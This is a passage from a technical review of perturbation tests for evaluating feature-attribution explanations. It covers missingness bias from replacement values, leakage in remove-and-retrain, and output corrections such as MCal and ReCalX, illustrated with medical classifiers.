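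This separation works best when both complete inputs are realistic. If the method creates $x^-$ by replacing a feature, the network's response to the replacement value becomes part of $d$. For example, in the three-feature model with $b = -1$, let $x^-$ be input A with feature 2 set to zero. If both inputs grow steadily from all zeros, their log-odds differ by 1 at every stage after the start, including the end. DECAF would classify the entire response as evidence, although feature 2 matters only because the model counts zeros.

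You's paper on DECAF states that the method doesn't identify the cause of a response, and that fragility could come from unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty near the decision boundary or poor calibration. It can therefore show that a response depends on how the input is revealed, but not that the network has learned a class cue.

### Reading the results together

The tests are more useful together, because a result that is ambiguous on its own may have only one likely explanation once the other results are known.

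| Results | Most likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All-replacement inputs get different confident labels for different constants, and the higher-scoring class changes with them | The replacement value is a class cue | Count how often each value occurs in each class of the training data |
| Every constant gets the same label, and that class scores near zero in all tests | A class with no pattern to remove, or a default answer | Insert a pattern from another class, and compare the output with the training class frequencies |
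| The all-replacement input is neutral, but partly blanked inputs shift toward one class | Lost content, or a response to the arrangement of the blanks | Blank the same amount in other shapes, away from known relevant features |
| All rankings tie with random order | The test can't grade explanations with this replacement | Change the replacement before judging any method |
| One explanation ties with random order under several replacements, while another separates clearly in the same class | The first explanation is poor | Check it against a planted feature |

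Of these procedures, only the all-replacement test with several constants and the comparison of different values at the same positions isolate the network's response to a replacement value. Neither depends on the quality of the explanation. Within each test, every value hides the same content, so differences in the network's response can't come from what is hidden. The tests can't establish whether the network learned the response from its training data or acquired it by accident.

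The KL measure and the random curves can also be computed without an explanation, but they combine the response to the replacement value with the effect of lost content. DS by class, SRG, the Perturbation Effect Size and the class-adjusted score also depend on the quality of the explanation. They can indicate that a result depends on the class or the replacement value, but not why.

### Controls in recent work

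Papers from 2026 don't yet share a common practice. Sridhar and colleagues report the shift in class frequencies, and You's study compares two ways of revealing the same images. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that out-of-distribution inputs can distort evaluations, but their paper is about how to justify choosing a faithfulness criterion.

Perturbation tests are still a common way to compare methods. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) report that their classifier is competitive with SHAP and two newer methods on a deletion test. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) go further and train a network to produce rankings that do well on insertion and deletion tests.

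Møller and colleagues replace pixels with the usual values, zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. They also check that their explanations change when they randomize the classifier's parameters. This check can reveal an explanation that ignores the trained classifier, but not a classifier that treats zeros as evidence for some class. If the classifier has this bias, a network trained to maximize the test score can learn to exploit it, and its explanations would then score highly partly for that reason.

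## Removing the bias: other replacement values, retraining and corrected outputs

A researcher who finds that a classifier treats black patches as a sign of "healthy" can use different patches, retrain the classifier on blanked scans, or correct its outputs without retraining it.

### Other replacement values

Picard and colleagues compared eleven replacements, including constant colors, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion rankings changed with the choice of replacement on a ResNet-50, and they were just as unreliable on a vision transformer.

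The insertion test ranked the methods more consistently on the ResNet-50, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. The test starts from a fully replaced image, and they argue that it favors methods whose first few restored pixels make the image resemble the network's training images again, which could happen with almost any replacement.

Some researchers want a replacement to remove the information in a region while keeping the image close to the training data. They measure removal by how far the network's logits fall, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. A replacement can also lower the logits a great deal and still favor a class, because softmax turns logits of 1 and −1 into the same probabilities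 as 11 and 9.

An image generator can fill the gap with realistic content, but that content can restore the evidence the test removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a husky by the snow around it. A correct explanation ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes the snow. The generator then fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings, so the output barely changes and the correct explanation scores poorly. If the test removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". In another of their examples, one explanation selected random pixels and the other selected a more structured set, but the generator restored much the same picture from both, so they would get the same deletion score.

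The generator's training data can also introduce a cue for one class. A generator trained mostly on brain scans of healthy patients would tend to replace a tumor with healthy tissue, which could push the classifier toward "healthy" even more strongly than a black patch does.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the image being explained. Their optimized image, which brings the features before the last layer close to zero, comes from this search:

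$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \bigl\| f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\|_2^2 .$$

This formula represents an image as a sum of waves. Their strengths $r$ stay at their average over the data set, which keeps the image fairly natural, and the program adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine how the waves line up. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to the chosen layer. The resulting image gave a better trade-off than the standard replacements. Part of that advantage follows from the design, since features near zero lead to low logits.

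Even then, the last layer's biases remain, and they could still favor the most common class if the training classes were unequal in size.

The search also optimizes a complete image, whereas a perturbation test pastes pieces of that image into a photograph. A piece pasted next to a dog's ear can create edges that neither picture contains, and the formula does nothing to keep the features of such mixtures near zero.

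### Removing pixels and training again

Retraining a network on images with replaced pixels should keep those pixels from disrupting it merely because they are unusual. The best-known version is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The researcher computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each with a fixed value, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The further accuracy falls on the altered test images, the better the explanation is supposed to be.

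But the new network can also learn from the positions of the replaced pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The new network can then tell the class from which side is blank, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a poor score.

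Rong and colleagues describe this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be, so it largely determines the grade. The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information that the mask adds once the altered image is known, and it cancels the second term only if the mask is hard to detect in that image.

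In the left-or-right example, if both classes are equally common and the mask covers the object completely, the class is 1 bit of information.

| How the gap looks | Remaining pixels, given the mask | Mask alone | Mask, given the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Indistinguishable from background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

Even with the object gone, the new network can be right every time if the gaps are black, but it can only guess if they are perfectly hidden.

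To find out how much real masks reveal about the class, the researchers trained a network on masks alone. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and masks from eight explanation methods. With the most revealing masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. A second small network could tell almost without error which pixels had received the fixed value, so the third term did little to cancel the second. In this setting, ROAR creates a new class cue because the explanations determine which pixels it replaces.

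Negative attribution scores can also distort ROAR. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports that they can lead to unexpectedly high accuracy after retraining. Features that count against a class rank last and stay in the image, so the new network can presumably learn from them. The paper recommends also retraining after removing the lowest-ranked features. If the explanation is good, accuracy should be higher in this test than when the highest-ranked features are removed.

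### Making the mask harder to see

Rong and colleagues' remedy, noisy linear imputation, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors plus a little noise. The four direct neighbors have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbors are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

They then checked how well different versions of the test agreed about the eight explanation methods. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings:

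| Rankings compared | Fixed value | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining made little difference with the new replacement values, so Rong and colleagues left it out. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), evaluates explanations on the original network. Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

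Agreement between versions doesn't show that the shared ranking is correct. Averaging neighbors also has a milder form of the husky problem. If an explanation marks scattered pixels inside a tumor, the neighboring pixels still show the tumor, so averaging them largely restores it. Removing the same number of pixels in one block erases more of the tumor, so ROAD could favor compact heat maps for reasons unrelated to the network.

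### Subtracting the explanation from the image

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing whole pixels is too crude to compare explanations. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One explanation scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, matching these differences, while another scores them 2, 1 and 0. A retrained network can separate the images as long as one of the first two pixels remains, so its accuracy falls only after both are removed. ROAR therefore gives the two explanations the same grade.

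GOAR instead subtracts the attribution scores from the image, with gradually increasing strength. Subtraction can leave a pattern that reveals the class, much as ROAR's masks do. To remove the pattern, the researchers add a little noise and run a diffusion model, a generator that turns noisy images into realistic ones. They then train a new network and count the images it has misclassified at any strength so far.

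One test used artificial data with a known difference between two classes and added increasing amounts of noise to a correct explanation. ROAR and ROAD gave the same results at every noise level, while GOAR rated the less noisy explanations as better. On three tabular datasets with known important features, GOAR's ratings had correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.66 with a measure of how well each explanation found those features, while ROAR's had correlations of −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87. On one of the other measures, however, a rival test scored 0.75 and GOAR scored 0.15.

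The diffusion model takes a lot of computing time, and it may fail to remove broad, smooth patterns. When Park and colleagues left the model out, every explanation method did worse than random.

Subtraction also suits some kinds of scores better than others. Subtracting a gradient from an image makes sense because a gradient describes a direction in which the input could change. It is less clear what it means to subtract a SHAP score, which is a share of the output, from a pixel's brightness. This may be one reason plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently did best. Park and colleagues concede that removing whole pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels, but maintain that such tests can't detect differences like the one in the three-pixel example.

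### Fine-tuning on random masks

ROAR's masks reveal the class because they come from the explanations. Random masks avoid this, and researchers can then use a single retrained network to evaluate every explanation method. Jethani and colleagues used this idea in Eval-X (2021), which masks each pixel with 50% probability during training.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the original network on random masks that cover up to a fixed share of the input. To grade an explanation, it removes a random selection of the highest-ranked features, never exceeding that share. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and fine-tuning removed up to 100. If an explanation highlights 400 pixels and the test would normally remove half of them, the limit means it removes 100 instead of 200.

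To check F-Fidelity, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into explanations, so that they knew the correct order of quality. The original explanations were heat maps from GradCAM, a method that uses a network's later layers, for a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When the tests removed the most relevant features, F-Fidelity's agreement with the known order was 0.60, where 1 is perfect and −1 is a complete reversal. The ordinary test scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, so both generally rated noisier explanations as better.

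Zheng and colleagues suspect that ROAR failed because of information leakage and possibly training difficulties. Leakage would explain the reversal well, because GradCAM highlights compact areas whose shapes may reveal the object. Adding noise to the explanation destroys those shapes, so the retrained network loses more accuracy and the noisier explanation scores better. Another possible cause in the ordinary test is that noise scatters the removed pixels, and scattered blanks can disrupt a network more than a single block.

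F-Fidelity did better when the starting explanation was SmoothGrad Squared, with perfect agreement. On recordings of boiler faults, its agreement was 0.86 when the tests removed the least relevant features, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary test and 0.36 for ROAR. The known order assumes that the original explanation was good, because adding noise couldn't have worsened an explanation that was already no better than noise.

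Random masks appear equally often in every class, so fine-tuning with them should not create a new association between masks and a particular class. It can also weaken an existing one.

### Which network the test describes

Suppose fine-tuning removes the class cue from the three-feature model, changing $b$ from −1 to 0. Input C's second feature is already zero, and an explanation that gives this feature a negative score is correct for the original model. The feature has no effect in the retrained model, so a test on that model would count that score as an error.

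ROAR departs further from the original network because it trains a new one from scratch. A correct explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" ranks this word first. If ROAR removes the word from all posts, the new classifier can learn to use other words, and its accuracy may hardly change. This result would show that the posts contain other clues to the class, but it would be weak evidence of which words the original classifier used.

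The two networks can agree on intact inputs and still respond differently to blanks, so comparing them only on intact inputs isn't enough.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes fine-tuning a language model with any combination of words masked, so that the test can be run on the model people want explained instead of a second one. Most masked language models are trained with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, while a perturbation test may mask anything from none to all of them. The proposal also includes a statistical check that masked inputs are not out-of-distribution. The method is useful to people who can still choose how to train their model, but not to a hospital that wants to explain a diagnosis made by a finished classifier.

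### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and pass its logits $z$ through a small correction called MCal:

$$R(z) = Wz + c.$$

With $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $c$ is a list of $m$ numbers. The researchers make pairs of an intact input $x$ and a partly blanked copy $x'$, and choose $W$ and $c$ to minimize the average cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(W,c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{CE}\bigl(R(f(x')),\, \hat{y}(x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

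Here $f(x')$ stands for the classifier's logits for the blanked copy, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class it predicts for the intact input. The correction is thus trained to recover that prediction, without using the true diagnosis.

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the corrected logits, which depend linearly on $W$ and $c$. The loss is therefore convex in $W$ and $c$, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Training took 5 seconds or less in the runs that the researchers timed.

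The brain scans have four classes (three types of tumor and "no tumor"), so the correction has only 20 numbers to learn. With ImageNet's thousand classes, it would have 1,001,000 and could memorize a small training set. In such cases, Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalizing large values or using only the diagonal of $W$.

The researchers recommend a separate correction for each share of blanked features. In the three-feature model with $b = -1$, canceling the cue requires adding 1 to the log-odds of class 1 after one replacement and 2 after two, so no single constant can do both. With the right constants, inputs A and B both score 0.45 on the perturbation test, as they would without a cue. In their experiments, the researchers fitted 16 corrections for images and 10 for text and tables.

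The table shows the KL measure of missingness bias on the eight medical data sets. The built-in support column covers dropping patches from the vision transformer (as Jain and colleagues did), masking words inside the language model, and using XGBoost's own handling of missing values.

| Data | Uncorrected | Other replacement | Retraining | Built-in support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
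| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| Patient records | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast tumor measurements | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

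MCal had the lowest bias on every data set except the brain scans, where retraining did better. Changing the replacement value made the bias worse on five of the eight data sets. For the three tabular data sets, the paper describes both the uncorrected model and the alternative as filling gaps with the mean, so it is unclear why their bias figures differ.

Built-in support for missing values increased the bias on three data sets and more than doubled it on two of the three data sets that used XGBoost. Each split in an XGBoost tree has a default branch for missing values. If few or no values were missing in training, the choice of default branch had little basis in the data, and many such defaults together could favor a class.

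The comparison with retraining isn't quite even, because MCal had a separate correction for each amount of blanking, while each retrained model was trained on inputs with about half of their features blanked and then used for all amounts. Sridhar and colleagues found that a single MCal correction typically did worse than retraining. In longer training runs, retraining sometimes beat MCal.

### Recovering a prediction after the evidence has gone

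MCal's training target stays the same even when the blanks cover the tumor. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60 scans "tumor" and 40 "healthy", and heavy blanking then hides the tumor in 50 of the 60. No tumor is then visible in 90 of the 100 scans, but the loss still counts "tumor" as the right answer for 50 of them.

If the classifier gives those 90 scans the same logits, the correction must give them all the same tumor probability. The loss is lowest when that probability is 50/90, or about 0.56, so all 90 scans get the label "tumor", including the 40 healthy ones.

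This is a reasonable probability for a patient from that group when most of the scan is hidden. It also resembles Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, which averages the output over inputs that agree on the visible features. But the corrected output now depends on both the visible tissue and how common tumors are among the training scans, which a doctor reading the heat map may not expect.

The target also doesn't distinguish bias from legitimate change, so MCal learns to reverse the shift from hiding tumors along with any shift from the black patches. Low values in the table therefore mean that the predictions kept their original class frequencies, which may not always be the right result.

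### Do the explanations improve?

Sridhar and colleagues also report better LIME and SHAP explanations for the brain scans. They use a measure called sufficiency, which keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked features and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(\mathrm{Top}_k(x))_{\hat{y}}.$$

MCal lowered sufficiency scores, and lower scores are better. But MCal's training raises the probability of the original prediction on blanked inputs, and sufficiency is the drop in that probability when only the selected parts of the input remain. Suppose a classifier gives "tumor" a probability of 0.95 on the intact scan and 0.40 when only five patches remain, so sufficiency is 0.55. If MCal raises 0.40 to 0.80, sufficiency improves to 0.15 even though the explanation still selects the same five patches.

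A second measure, sensitivity, is how far the probability falls when the $k$ highest-ranked features are missing. A larger drop is better when judging an explanation, because it suggests that the features mattered. The researchers instead use sensitivity to judge the model, where a smaller drop means more robustness, and MCal made the drop smaller. We would expect lower values on both measures if the correction simply made the output more resistant to blanking.

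Grading a random ranking on the corrected model would help show whether the explanations themselves improved. If the random ranking's sufficiency improves as much as LIME's, the correction has changed the test more than the explanations. The selected heat maps in the paper depend less on the training target. In them, LIME gave less importance after the correction to patches at the border of the scan, where tumors are less likely to be. But a few examples can't show how often this happens.

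### Correcting confidence alone

Decker and colleagues also correct the outputs, but their method, ReCalX, changes only how confident the classifier is. It divides all the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. ReCalX uses the true labels to fit a separate temperature for each range of blanking.

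Under zero replacement, this cut the highest calibration error at any amount of blanking by about 97% for both the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. A single temperature fitted to intact images raised the transformer's highest error from 0.262 to 0.306, so calibrating a model on ordinary inputs isn't enough to calibrate it on blanked ones.

Temperature scaling can't change which class has the highest logit, so a masked photograph labelled "crossword puzzle" keeps that label at every temperature. In the three-feature model with $b = -1$, replacing feature 1 of input A leaves log-odds of −1, although the remaining features contain no evidence for either class. Dividing −1 by a finite temperature never gives 0, but adding 1 does. Sridhar and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that Decker and colleagues focus on confidence while they themselves focus on shifts between classes.

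Temperature scaling can't change the predicted labels, so it shouldn't change the missingness bias either. Yet on the chest X-rays the MCal paper reports a bias of 0.165 with temperature scaling and 0.170 without it. The difference must come from something else, perhaps the random choice of patches, so it gives a rough idea of the noise in the MCal results. It is small compared with the reductions that MCal achieved.

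Decker and colleagues tested whether better calibration leads to better explanations by removing features and retraining. On an electricity data set, retraining without the three highest-ranked features increased the model's loss by 33% when the ranking used the correction and by 24% when it didn't. This is better evidence than sufficiency, because the retrained models don't include the correction. The masks also can't reveal the class, because the test removes the same columns from every row. However, the test measures which features are useful in the data as a whole, and these may differ from the ones behind a particular prediction.

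For individual predictions, the paper proves a limit on how far an explanation can be from the one that a perfectly calibrated model would give. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the mean squared difference is at most

$$2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the highest calibration error. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4. At this confidence level, the theorem therefore doesn't show that reducing the calibration error brings an explanation any closer to the ideal one.

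### Where the position of the blanks matters

MCal and ReCalX use only the logits and the amount of blanking, so they can't account for where the blanks are. This limits how much they can help with occlusion, which blanks one patch at a time, so every altered scan gets the same correction. With two classes, the patches keep their order as long as the correction doesn't reverse the direction of the log-odds. If a black patch at the edge of the scan lowers the probability of "tumor" more than one in the middle, for reasons unrelated to the tissue underneath, the edge will still rank higher after such a correction.
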